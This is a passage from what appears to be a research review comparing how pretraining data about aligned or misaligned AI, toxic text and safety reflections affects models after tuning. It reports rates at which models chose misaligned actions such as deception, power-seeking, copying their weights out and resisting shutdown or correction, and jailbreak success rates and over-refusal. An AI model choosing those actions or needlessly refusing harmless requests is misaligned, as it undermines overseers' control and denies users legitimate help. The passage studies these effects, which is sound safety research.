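After this, the model with added misalignment text chose the misaligned action 26.9% of the time with no system prompt, compared with 34.9% for the unfiltered model. It also overtook the filtered model, which had been 20 points better before tuning. Telling the models that they were helpful, honest and harmless widened the misalignment model's lead over the unfiltered model to nearly 13 points. The system prompt "You are an AI assistant" is the closest match to what the base models had been told, which was only that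 they were an AI. With that prompt, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 41.0% of the time, barely better than before tuning, compared with 26.8% for the misalignment model.

The model with added alignment text scored best in every measurement, even though tuning made it slightly worse. The base models' scores were therefore enough to pick the best of these four datasets, but they would have misled a team deciding whether to filter out stories about dangerous AI. The base scores suggest that such stories do harm and that removing them helps, while the tuned scores suggest that adding more of them helps more than removing them.

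The results on the textbook questions make it harder to dismiss the reversal as memorisation. Training on the misalignment text made no difference to the base model's performance on these questions, but after tuning, the model trained on that text did ten points better than the unfiltered model.

### Adding the documents late

The team also trained versions that saw the synthetic documents only near the end of training, either during midtraining or in a short extra stage after it. These are the rates on the article questions, with no system prompt after tuning.

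| Documents | When the model saw them | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Alignment | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Alignment | After midtraining | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Misalignment | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misalignment | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Misalignment | After midtraining | 73.5% | 45.7% |

In the base models, later documents have a larger effect in both directions, because the extra stage ends just before the test and half of its text is about the scenarios in the questions. Tuning removes this advantage. The base model that had seen the alignment documents last almost never chose the misaligned action, but after tuning it was about level with the version that had seen them throughout, and the midtraining version was clearly worse than both. The versions differ in the amount of data as well as timing, since the late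 versions saw about 500 million synthetic tokens and the others 5.5 billion. That makes the late versions look data-efficient, and Tice and colleagues recommend late insertion partly because a developer can try it without pretraining again.

The misalignment rows matter more for the reversal. When misalignment text was added late, the tuned model did about ten points worse than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues had found the same in a December 2025 draft, where the misalignment model was trained on its documents only during midtraining. After tuning, and with no system prompt, that model also did worse than the unfiltered model, scoring 60% against 46%. So the reversal appears only when misalignment text is present throughout pretraining, and only one model was trained that way.

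Tuning generally lowered high rates and raised low ones across the team's eleven checkpoints. The model trained with misalignment text throughout scored 26.9% after tuning, below the prediction of about 37% from a straight line fitted to the other ten. Before tuning, its rate had also dropped sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though its share of misalignment documents hadn't changed. The team found no obvious fault in the set-up to explain the drop.

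The team ran each condition once, and its error bars show only the spread across the eight question formats. It cites research suggesting that training is fairly stable from seed to seed, but the reversal compares two separate pretraining runs, and the unfiltered one came from an earlier project, so chance differences between the runs could have contributed. The late versions branch off from the unfiltered run, so chance differences in pretraining can't explain why they ended up worse than it. This comparison, in which misalignment text does lasting harm, is therefore better controlled. Repeating the two runs behind the reversal would help a great deal, and would cost about $70,000 at the team's estimate of $35,000 per model.

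The December draft reported that benign fine-tuning returned the unfiltered and misalignment models to their base rates, which fitted the "elasticity" account of safety loss. The team withdrew this result after the effect vanished with far more fine-tuning data, and a note on the draft reads "we were mostly reading tea leaves". In the final version, Tice and colleagues trained the tuned models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice and Python questions, and each model's rate stayed roughly where tuning had left it. This counts against using benign fine-tuning as a general way to recover what a model learned in pretraining, though it may work for refusals if not for choices like these.

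### A recipe aimed at something else

Tice and colleagues attribute the best model's slight decline after tuning to a mismatch between the tuning data and their evaluation questions. The questions are about loss of control, including deception, power-seeking and resistance to shutdown. The recipe's safety data comes mostly from sets such as WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, and trains models to handle users who want something dangerous or toxic. A model can learn to do that without learning whether it should copy its own weights to an outside server.

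The mismatch makes this a poor test of whether pretraining data is more effective than safety tuning, as Tice and colleagues acknowledge, because the models weren't tuned for the behaviour being tested. But it makes checkpoints easier to compare. Maini and colleagues' recipe contained many requests like those in their test, and it pushed every model's ASR close to zero. Tice and colleagues' recipe left the tuned models between 13% and 35%, far enough apart to rank. However, the ranking may apply only to developers whose tuning also doesn't address that behaviour.

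*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small share of fine-tuning examples can largely override what a model learned from earlier documents. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a large base model, on 190 million tokens of documents about a fictional shipping business whose dispatchers follow a charter of rules even when this costs money. After ordinary instruction tuning, they trained it on 8,192 dispatching decisions in which the charter and the highest profit pointed to the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit over the charter, and the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

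Tice and colleagues' recipe somewhat resembles the first version, in that it does little to steer the model toward any one answer to their questions. Tuning on a few thousand conversations about shutdown or deception might have shrunk the differences between their checkpoints or changed the order again. This extrapolates from a toy business to a broader set of choices, but it would be easy to check.

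Baines and colleagues also found that the two versions of the model were nearly indistinguishable in conversation. Both knew the charter and said they valued rules over profit, although one now mostly ignored the charter when choosing ships. A two-choice question about what an AI should do is closer to that conversation than to choosing ships, and may partly measure what a model has read about good conduct.

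OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, supports the same conclusion. The company trained a base model the size of its o4-mini on about 340 million tokens from one or the other of Tice and colleagues' two document sets, then applied reasoning training with no safety data. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the models ranked in the expected order, though closer together. In chat tests, the order mostly disappeared. In tests where the model acted as an agent, average scores did not differ significantly among the two models and a third that had skipped the documents.

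### Toxic text that made detoxifying easier

Tice and colleagues suggest that their reversal may reflect an effect that Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found for toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. Li, Chen and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on the same 20 billion or so tokens of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, plus enough 4chan posts to make up 0% to 25% of the data, in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models on each mixture, with different seeds.

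To measure toxicity, Li and colleagues gave each model 3,000 openings from each of two datasets, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, and had an automatic scorer rate the continuations from 0 to 100. They tested the base models, then retested them with several kinds of correction, including a short instruction to be respectful, SFT and DPO on general-purpose data, and steering, which shifts the model's internal activations while it writes. For steering, they trained linear classifiers to separate toxic from harmless text, picked the 30 attention heads where the classifiers worked best, and shifted those heads' activations in the non-toxic direction.

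| Correction | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean data | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

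The clean model looks better only in the first row. After SFT, the model with 4chan data leads by about two points, which a team might reasonably call a tie. After DPO, it leads by 11 points on one dataset and nearly 17 on the other. Two ordinary forms of light tuning on the same pair of checkpoints therefore give very different impressions of how much the pretraining data matters. Li and colleagues don't report the spread between seeds for these rows, and the SFT gap is small enough that the spread matters.

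The steering figures somewhat overstate the 4chan model's advantage, because strong steering also damaged its general language ability more than the clean model's. That ability is usually measured by average prediction loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better. Strong steering raised the loss from 2.60 to 2.88 for the clean model and from 2.62 to 3.23 for the 4chan model. A fairer comparison is between the clean model under strong steering and the 4chan model under medium steering, which raised its loss to 2.85. The 4chan model still does much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

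Under steering, toxicity was lowest with 10% 4chan data and rose beyond that, though it stayed below the clean model's. After SFT and DPO, the best share was between 10% and 15%.

These results concern offensive language, which is quite different from helping with a crime. Li and colleagues also tested adversarial suffixes on 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% of requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the model trained with 4chan data. That difference is 15 requests, which is too small to support a firm conclusion.

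### Does a model have to know harm to avoid it?

Li and colleagues' explanation starts from the way a network stores concepts. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of internal activations. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap, and pushing on one disturbs others. They measure this "entanglement" for a concept $i$ with unit direction $v_i$ as its largest overlap with any other concept:

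$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

The argument is that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity in a direction it mostly uses for other features, so training or steering against toxicity also affects those features. With more toxic examples, the model develops a separate direction for toxicity, which training or steering can suppress with little effect on anything else.

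They tested the first half of this on a tiny transformer that had to fit 12 patterns into 4 dimensions. When one group of patterns was rare in the training data, its directions overlapped more with the others, and the overlap shrank as the researchers added examples. In the Olmo models, linear classifiers separated toxic from harmless text more accurately when the model's training data included 4chan, but the average gain was only about one percentage point. That comparison also used the model trained on 25% 4chan data, well above the share that made the model easiest to correct. The models' ability to label text as toxic also kept improving up to 25%, while the benefit under steering peaked at 10%, so better recognition may be necessary for that benefit but evidently isn't enough.

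Sam and colleagues' results suggest the same gap. The base models that best recognised unsafe text were the safest with SafeBeam, but not under ordinary sampling. Some exposure to unsafe text still seems to help, because training on only the safest text gave poor results in both their experiments and Maini and colleagues' experiment.

The explanation accounts for the reversal in Tice and colleagues' results. In the guessing formula, reading about misaligned AI would lower $g$, the share of questions on which the model can't tell which option is bad. Tuning would then lower $m$, its rate of bad choices when it can tell. A model that knew the difference but had no settled preference would score about 50% before tuning and could improve a lot, while one that mostly guessed would also start near 50% but stay there. This fits the textbook questions too, where the misalignment model started level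 with the unfiltered one and finished ten points ahead.

The late versions are harder to reconcile with the idea that knowledge of bad behaviour helps. They were trained on half a billion tokens about misaligned AI and could clearly distinguish the options, or they couldn't have scored 67% and 73.5%. Tuning lowered their rates by 23 and 28 points, compared with 10 for the unfiltered model, so in one sense they were easier to correct. But checkpoints that start high tend to fall further, and these still finished worse than the unfiltered model. Even if knowledge of bad behaviour helps, a recently learned tendency to predict it can evidently outweigh that benefit.

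This explanation can be tested directly, without further training, by giving the tuned checkpoints the two instructions that Tice and colleagues used to validate their questions. They asked GPT-5.2 to answer once as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and once as a misaligned AI would. Its misaligned choices rose from under 1% to 99%, so it could tell the options apart almost every time. The same test would show how well each tuned checkpoint can tell them apart. If the explanation is right, the model trained with misalignment text throughout should show a wider gap between its two scores than the unfiltered model.

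Even if it does, it doesn't follow that a corpus should contain endorsements of bad behaviour. Many of Tice and colleagues' alignment documents describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and rejects it, so the model trained on them also learned about misalignment, and it did best both before and after tuning. OpenAI's results are broadly similar. On its chat tests, models trained on either set of documents were at least as well aligned as the model trained on neither, and on one benchmark the model trained on the misalignment set did best. OpenAI has no firm explanation, but suggests that either set might make alignment failures more salient to the model, which would help it learn good behaviour from later training.

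The argument also seems to hold for only some kinds of harm. In *Deep Ignorance*, the project that supplied the unfiltered checkpoint, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from pretraining. The models then resisted up to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see bad examples to control propensities such as toxicity or a willingness to comply, because it can show these without any precise knowledge. Dangerous technical knowledge, however, comes from a small number of documents, so a model that never reads them has little to suppress.

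A developer would still want such a model to refuse questions about the missing subject, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested whether that is harder to teach. The experiment removed medicine, a stand-in for a dangerous field, from the pretraining text of 1.8-billion-parameter models. All the models then got the same training to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones, repeated with three seeds. When the filter had replaced individual medical tokens with a blank marker, the model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The proposed reason is that models can easily tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, whereas toxic text is mostly made of ordinary words. When the filter had removed whole documents, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical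 ones, a failure that a test without harmless requests would miss.

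## Synthetic Persona Pretraining: when the tuning recipe favours one checkpoint

The same tuning data can suit one checkpoint better than another, even when the recipe is fixed to make the comparison fair. *Beyond Safe Data* found this when it matched the safety verdicts in tuning to those in pretraining. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of match directly in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They tuned all their models on answers that resembled text only some of the models had seen in pretraining, then tested tuning on ordinary answers instead.

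### Comments in an assistant's voice

The project starts from the idea that a model learns to imitate many personas (speakers with stable traits and values) in pretraining, and that tuning combines them into the assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports this with its finding that the internal directions for persona traits form during pretraining, and that tuning builds on them without erasing them. If this idea is right, a developer could write the desired assistant into the pretraining text instead of relying on the web to provide suitable personas.

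Minder and colleagues wrote a constitution of 35 short articles on subjects such as honesty, autonomy and harm. They then gave a Qwen model the first part of a web document and had it write a brief first-person reflection that cited relevant articles by number. They inserted the reflection where that part of the document ended, after a special marker that would later open the assistant's turn in chat.

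About 10% of the documents got a reflection. These were all the documents that Maini and colleagues' classifier scored 3 or higher, plus an equal amount of harmless text. Reflections averaged 53 tokens, so they made up only 0.55% of the training text. The model could not attend to a reflection when predicting the rest of the document, so it learned the web text as if the reflections were not there.

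The team trained five models at each of two sizes: 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The standard and filtered models had no reflections in their training data, and the filtered model also did not learn from the documents scored 3 or higher. The early model had reflections throughout pretraining, the late model had the same reflections only in midtraining, and the fifth model had them at both stages. Until midtraining, all five went through the same documents in the same order.

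All the models then had the same SFT on 300,000 single-turn conversations. Ordinary user requests made up 90%, and safety prompts from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix made up the rest. The Qwen model that had written the reflections also wrote the answers, again with the constitution in its instructions, so the answers shared the reflections' tone and numbered citations. The models trained on reflections had therefore learned some of this style before SFT. They had also seen the marker in training, whereas the team had to add it to the vocabularies of the standard and filtered models just before tuning.

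### A difference that tuning brought out

Minder and colleagues ran three tests. The first has 678 questions about a constitution, each with four possible actions, only one of which follows the constitution. The model does not see the constitution during the test. The second uses AIRiskDilemmas, a set of moral dilemmas in which an AI chooses between two actions, and counts how often the model picks an action involving deception, power-seeking or another risky behaviour. In one dilemma, an AI finds fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them to keep the drug available. The third measures the average attack success rate (ASR) across eight sets of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. An attack counts as successful if any of five answers is harmful.

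On the constitution questions, the tuned models picked whichever option came first about 95% of the time, so the team showed each question with its options in four orders and added up the probabilities for each option. In an audit of the dilemmas, only 42.8% of the labels for risky behaviour were clearly correct. The team kept only the dilemmas with correct labels, though the models ranked in the same order on the original set.

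The team gave the 3-billion-parameter base models the same questions in plain text. The prompts differed before and after tuning, so the absolute scores are not comparable, but the gaps between models are.

| Early model's lead over the standard model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution questions | 2.8 points | 11.5 points |
| Moral dilemmas | 2.8 points | 18.2 points |

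This reverses the pattern in *Safety Pretraining*. The base models performed similarly, and tuning revealed a difference. Before tuning, the early model's lead on the constitution questions was small enough to be due to chance. A team that compared only base models could reasonably have concluded that the reflections had little effect.

The way the team tested the base models may partly explain this. In pretraining, the marker came before every reflection, so a plain-text question without it may never have elicited the persona that the reflections describe. Testing the early base model with the marker in front of its answer would show whether the values were already there. Even before tuning, repeating the reflections in midtraining lowered the early model's rate of risky choices from 67.1% to 56.9%, while the same midtraining had little effect on a model that had not been trained on them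 before.

The models ranked differently on jailbreaks. All three models with reflections had a lower ASR than the standard and filtered models, and the two with reflections in midtraining had the lowest. One of these two, the late model, was hardly better than the standard model at the dilemmas. The early model led on the dilemmas overall, but the standard model did best on those about resisting human correction, which many safety researchers would consider among the most important.

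### Persona binding

Minder and colleagues argue that tuning has to attach the assistant role to the persona in the reflections rather than to another character from the web text. They call this persona binding. To find out what it depends on, they changed one part of the recipe at a time. They replaced either the constitution-based answers with the source datasets' original answers to the same prompts, or the pretraining marker with the default one.

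Suppose $S(c, r)$ is the score of checkpoint $c$ after recipe $r$, with higher scores being better. For the early model $E$ and the standard model $B$, the team compared how much each gained from a matched recipe $m$ over an unmatched one $u$:

$$D = \big[S(E,m) - S(E,u)\big] - \big[S(B,m) - S(B,u)\big]$$

Rearranging the terms gives

$$D = \big[S(E,m) - S(B,m)\big] - \big[S(E,u) - S(B,u)\big]$$

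so $D$ is also the change in the gap between the two checkpoints when the recipe changes. If $D$ is zero, either recipe gives the same answer about the pretraining data.

For the moral dilemmas, matching the answers gave a large positive $D$, and the early model had an advantage only with the matched answers. The effect was much smaller for the constitution questions and jailbreaks. Matching the marker had little effect on any of the three.

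The late model had been trained on the same reflections behind the same marker, and more recently, yet it gained about as much from the matched answers as the standard model did. Familiarity with the style was evidently not enough for a model to gain more from the recipe, and something about training on the reflections throughout pretraining mattered.

The matched answers also helped the standard model. At 3 billion parameters, they improved all five models on all three tests. At 1.7 billion, they lowered the average ASR from 35.1–43.7% to 13.9–19.4%, depending on the model. Most of that drop comes from better tuning data and is not evidence about pretraining. But because the matched recipe was better for the standard model too, a developer who controls both stages would choose it for either checkpoint, and the comparison is fair for that developer.

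It is less fair for someone who plans to release the base weights. Other people will tune the model on whatever conversations they have, and the results with the original answers suggest that the early model would then lose most of its advantage on the dilemmas. Its advantage on the other two tests depends less on the recipe, which makes that advantage a safer basis for choosing the dataset.

Another experiment tested whether the tuned assistant draws on its pretraining. The team removed every tuning example that cited a given article, tuned on the rest, and then gave the model prompts where that article was relevant. Across five articles, the early model cited the excluded article at 21% of its normal rate on average. It still cited four of the five, and the fifth was rare in the pretraining reflections. The standard model never cited an excluded article.

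The standard model was bound to score zero because it had never seen those articles. The early model's 21% is better evidence, since it shows that material from pretraining can appear in the assistant's answers even when no tuning example mentions it. But nearly four-fifths of the citations disappeared, so the link between pretraining and the assistant's answers is weak. A citation is also only a few characters of text, and a model might cite the article on manipulation without being any less manipulative.

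The same doubt about fairness applies to the team's experiments on how to write reflections. At the smaller size, they tried reflections in the third person, plain summaries, and reflections on only harmful or only harmless documents. The third-person version and the summaries did little better than the standard model on the constitution test. A model may learn values best from a first-person speaker, but the tuning may also have favoured the first-person version, because all the versions were tuned on first-person answers modelled on the first-person reflections. The team would need to tune the third-person model on answers that suit it before ruling that version out.

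### Two findings about the marker

In a preliminary report in May 2026, the same team had concluded that the marker was crucial, though they had tested only 1.7-billion-parameter models, and only on jailbreaks. When tuning used the marker from pretraining, the early model's ASR was about 60% below the standard model's, whether the tuning data was matched answers or an ordinary mix. When the ordinary mix used a different marker, the early model's ASR was 8% above the standard model's.

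In the full paper, the answers have a large effect, mainly on the dilemmas, and the marker has little. The earlier experiments could not have found the effect of the answers because they did not include any dilemmas. When the team later gave the dilemmas to models of the smaller size, the matched and original answers produced similar results. That part of the contrast therefore comes from what the team measured and the size of the models.

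The disagreement about the marker's effect on jailbreaks is harder to explain, because several things changed at once. The earlier ordinary mix came from UltraChat, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, so both its prompts and its answers differed from those in the matched data. The full paper kept the prompts the same. It also used eight sets of attacks instead of five, a different judge, and the worst of five answers instead of a single answer.

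The earlier percentages were also relative, and the rates behind them were low. With matched answers, the early model's ASR was 1.7%, which implies about 4.6% for the standard model. The cut of more than 60% was therefore a difference of about three percentage points on nearly saturated tests, where a few prompts could change the ratio a lot. The full paper compares percentage points on harder attacks, where the ASR of the model that saw reflections at both stages fell from 39% with the original answers to 12% with the matched ones. This measure is more reliable, so the full paper's finding that the marker matters little probably deserves more weight. Testing the earlier checkpoints with the new attacks would settle the question.

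The marker can still matter at test time. The team also took models tuned with their usual chat template and tested them without it, putting five neutral questions and answers in plain text before each prompt. Refusal rates fell sharply in every model, and most in those trained on reflections. Scores on the dilemmas and constitution questions barely changed. A tester who leaves out the template could therefore measure these models' choices fairly accurately but badly underestimate how often they refuse.

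### How much safety data to include

The share of safety prompts in the recipe can also hide or reveal differences. Minder and colleagues varied it from 0% to 60% while keeping the total at 300,000 conversations. ASR dropped sharply when they first added safety prompts, but fell only modestly further beyond 5%, or 15,000 conversations. Scores on the constitution questions and dilemmas hardly changed with the share, and the two models with early reflections stayed ahead on both.

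A recipe with no safety prompts tests whether a checkpoint will refuse as an assistant when tuning hasn't taught it to. Among tuning recipes, this comes closest to measuring the effect of pretraining alone, and it should separate checkpoints well if some of them learned to refuse from their pretraining text. However, the reflections were not refusals, so this setting may understate how much they help a model learn to refuse later. The 0% mix was also not entirely free of safety content, because the generator that wrote the answers to everyday requests was following the constitution.

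Tuning with a little safety data tests how readily a checkpoint learns to refuse from a few examples. This is useful to a developer because a checkpoint that needs fewer examples will probably cope better with harmful requests outside the tuning data. However, the sweep has no setting between 0% and 5%, where the ASR falls most. A few hundred or a few thousand safety prompts might separate the checkpoints better than either end of that range. Baines and colleagues' shipping experiment, in which 164 examples reversed most of a model's decisions, suggests that such small amounts can matter.

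When a tuning recipe contains a lot of safety data, the measured ASR mostly reflects the recipe. Such a recipe resembles what a careful developer would do, so it gives a realistic estimate of the finished assistant's ASR, and it shows which differences between checkpoints remain after safety tuning. With 60% safety data, all the models with reflections still had lower ASRs than the standard and filtered models. But that share leaves only 120,000 conversations about other topics, and a team would need to check closely for over-refusal.

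The results for values were stable across the sweep, but every mix used the constitution-based answers, the part of the recipe that the dilemmas depend on most. The sweep therefore shows only that the ranking does not depend on the number of safety prompts when the answers are matched. Extending that finding to ordinary tuning would require a second sweep with the original answers.

The team also trained the tuned models further on 60,000 chemistry examples, much as Maini and colleagues had done with school mathematics. ASR on direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought ASR back to about 2% for every model. Benign fine-tuning had separated the *Safety Pretraining* checkpoints, but it did not favour the early model's refusals in this study. The early model did keep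 its lead on the dilemmas and constitution questions.

Even that result depended on how the team asked the questions. After the chemistry training, the models tended to start a sentence instead of giving an answer letter. The early model scored 40.1% on the constitution test with the usual prompt, but more than 55% when the prompt supplied the start of an answer, such as "The best course of action is option". Without the second prompt, the team could have mistaken a change in answering style for a large loss of values.

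### SafeLM with different tuning

Comparisons between published models usually can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of tuning. SafeLM's lower helpfulness in *Beyond Safe Data*, for example, could have come from either stage. Minder and colleagues tested the released assistant, then tuned SafeLM's base checkpoint with their own recipe.

The released version of SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless prompts. The retuned version refused 17.3%, close to the 13.6% to 17.2% range of the team's own 1.7-billion-parameter models. Both versions share the same base checkpoint, so much of the over-refusal must have come from SafeLM's original tuning. But jailbreaks also succeeded more often against the retuned version, so some of the released version's robustness came from that tuning too.

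Neither version is a neutral test of SafeLM's pretraining. The original tuning suited SafeLM because its examples used the warning tag from SafeLM's pretraining text. The new recipe had no such tags and used a marker SafeLM had never seen. SafeLM had also trained on ten times as many tokens as the models it was compared with. In the preliminary tests, the choice of tuning data changed which model looked safer. The early model was comparable to SafeLM or safer after tuning on matched answers, but slightly less safe after tuning on a mix more like SafeLM's own.

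### A gap that grows with scale

The dilemma results give reason to doubt that the winner of a data ablation on small models will also win at full size. Teams usually run their ablations on small models and assume that it will. The figures below are differences in percentage points after the matched tuning.

| Early model's advantage | 1.7B, 100B tokens | 3B, 500B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Over the late model, dilemmas | About 4 | 19 |
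| Over the late model, hardest constitution questions | About 7 | 14 |
| Over the standard model, dilemmas | About 2 | 18 |
| Over the standard model, hardest constitution questions | About 6 | 18 |

On jailbreaks, the late model matched or slightly beat the early one at both sizes. On the dilemmas, late reflections worked nearly as well as early ones at the smaller size but produced almost none of the gain at the larger size. A team that tested only the smaller models might therefore have chosen late insertion because it takes less compute to try, and lost most of the benefit when it moved to the larger model.

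One explanation is that a model needs more capacity or more training before it can apply values from comments on web pages to an unfamiliar dilemma. Another is that the small models could barely do the tests. The small standard model scored 26% on the constitution questions, where guessing gives 25%. A score that close to chance may not reflect values the model has partly learned.

With only two sizes and one pretraining run for each model, it is hard to say how smooth the growth is or how much of it is chance. The confidence intervals cover variation between test questions but not between training runs. The cause of the growth is also unclear, because the larger models had more parameters, five times as many training tokens and a somewhat different architecture. Still, the gap on the dilemmas grew by about 15 points, so it is risky to treat a null result from a small model as evidence that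 a dataset has no effect.

### The same settings or the best settings

A recipe also fixes the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Minder and colleagues tried several rates, chose 1 × 10⁻⁴, and used it for every model so that differences between the models could not come from tuning the settings separately for each one.

Using identical settings for every checkpoint is a sensible default. If a team searches for the best settings for each checkpoint, the result depends partly on how hard it searched, and choosing the settings with the lowest ASR favours lucky runs. Identical settings also suit a developer who wants to know which dataset works best in an established tuning pipeline.

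However, the same learning rate can affect two checkpoints very differently. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints from different points in OLMo-1B's pretraining and tuned each one on a chat dataset. The base model kept improving as pretraining went on. After tuning, though, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction following than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. The researchers did not find this drop in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

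To study the cause, they pretrained much smaller models on 4 to 128 billion tokens. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights did more damage to the models with longer pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also worsened general text prediction more in those models. So the same recipe can disturb one checkpoint more than another.

Choosing the learning rate separately for each checkpoint solves only part of the problem. Springer and colleagues did this in the OLMo-1B experiment, and the longer-trained checkpoint still performed worse. In the small models, separate rates removed the damage on some tasks but not others. A lower rate protects what the model learned in pretraining but may leave it worse at the new task.

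Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace much of the effect to the falling learning rate at the end of pretraining. They look at sharpness, a measure of how steeply the loss rises when the weights move away from their current values. In simple networks, with learning rate $\eta$, sharpness tends to grow during training until it reaches about

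$$\frac{2}{\eta}$$

so lowering the rate raises this ceiling and lets the model settle in a sharper region. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, sharpness stayed flat while the pretraining rate was constant and then rose steeply once the rate began to fall. The amount that the model forgot during fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational, and most of their models had only 1 to 3 billion parameters, but that is also the usual size for data ablations.

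Neither study measured safety, so applying their results to refusals and values is an inference. The results suggest that identical settings are reasonable for comparing checkpoints with the same length of pretraining and the same learning-rate schedule. Minder and colleagues' early and standard models meet both conditions. Retuning SafeLM at the same learning rate is more questionable, because its pretraining was so much longer.

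The late model is a less obvious case. Its midtraining took nearly three times as many steps as the final stage it replaced, with the learning rate falling throughout. If that left the model sharper, the same tuning would change it more, which might help it learn refusals from the safety data but also make it lose other things. This could partly explain why late reflections did so well against jailbreaks and so poorly on the dilemmas. But the model with reflections at both stages had the same long midtraining and kept its lead on the dilemmas, so the schedule alone can't explain the late model's poor results there.

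Rofin and colleagues found that tuning each checkpoint until it fits the tuning data equally well does not make the treatment equal either. At the same training loss, models tuned at higher learning rates had moved further from their pretrained representations and lost more general ability. In a safety comparison, a high rate may therefore erase more of the effect of the pretraining data, whether good or bad, than a low rate would.

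Testing several learning rates would take little compute, because the matched tuning set contains 145 million tokens, about 0.03% of the 500 billion used to pretrain a 3-billion-parameter model. A team could tune every checkpoint at three or four rates and publish all the safety scores, along with the rate that gave each checkpoint the lowest loss on held-out tuning conversations. That loss doesn't depend on the safety results, so using it to choose the rate gives no checkpoint extra chances at a low ASR. If the same dataset gives the best safety score at every rate, the choice of rate doesn't affect the decision. If the best dataset changes with the rate, the team should choose the dataset using the rate it plans to use for the finished assistant.

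## The final-window experiment: checkpoints that match after fine-tuning and then diverge

Developers usually follow SFT with preference tuning, reinforcement learning or both, so anyone who compares pretraining data only after SFT is assuming that the later stages will affect every checkpoint alike. In July 2026, Lu and colleagues tested this assumption. They gave copies of one partly trained model different text for about the last 1% of pretraining, then tuned all the copies in the same way. After SFT, the copies refused harmful requests about equally often. After one more stage, unrelated to safety, some copies had lost far more of their refusals than others.

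### Six endings to one pretraining run

The experiment starts from an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute, taken after 49 billion of its about 4 trillion training tokens. The researchers made six copies, or branches, and trained each on another 500 million tokens of one kind of text. They call these 500 million tokens the final window. They repeated the smaller corpora to reach that length, so training covered the safety text about 2.3 times.

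| Final window | What it contained | Refusals kept during DPO, compared with the web branch |
|---|---|---|
| Web | FineWeb-Edu pages | (baseline) |
| DCLM | Web pages chosen by a different filter | No better |
| Mathematics | Mathematical web pages | No better |
| Normative text | Guidelines for AI models, writing on alignment, surveys of people's values | Slightly better on two tests, worse on the third |
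| Synthetic education | Textbook-style text written by a language model | Better on two tests, little different on the third |
| Safety text | Harmful requests with unsafe draft answers, critiques and revisions | Better on all three tests |

The researchers then fine-tuned all six branches with SFT on the same 100,000 examples, which include refusals. Next, they applied DPO using 60,000 answer pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which an AI judge scored the answers. Training on these pairs mainly rewards helpfulness. The researchers repeated the SFT, DPO and testing with three seeds but trained each window only once.

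The researchers counted refusals on AdvBench, BeaverTails and the 200 harmful requests in XSTest, which resemble the harmless requests in the same set. About a fifth of the BeaverTails requests also appeared in the sources of the safety text, so they removed them before computing the main results.

### Erosion and protection

Lu and colleagues define a branch's erosion as the refusal rate it loses between the end of SFT and the end of the next stage. For branch $c$,

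$$E(c) = R(\theta_c^{\text{SFT}}) - R(\theta_c^{\text{next}})$$

Its protection is how much less it loses than the web branch:

$$P(c) = E(\text{web}) - E(c)$$

These are the results for DPO, in percentage points.

| Test | Web branch loses | Safety branch loses | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, harmful requests | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
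| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

After SFT, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests on average and the safety branch refused 88.2%. DPO lowered the web branch's rate by 32.2 points to 57.3% and the safety branch's by 24.0 points to 64.2%. The protection is the difference between these drops, 8.2 points.

Someone who tested only the finished models would see a slightly smaller gap. Rearranging the definition gives

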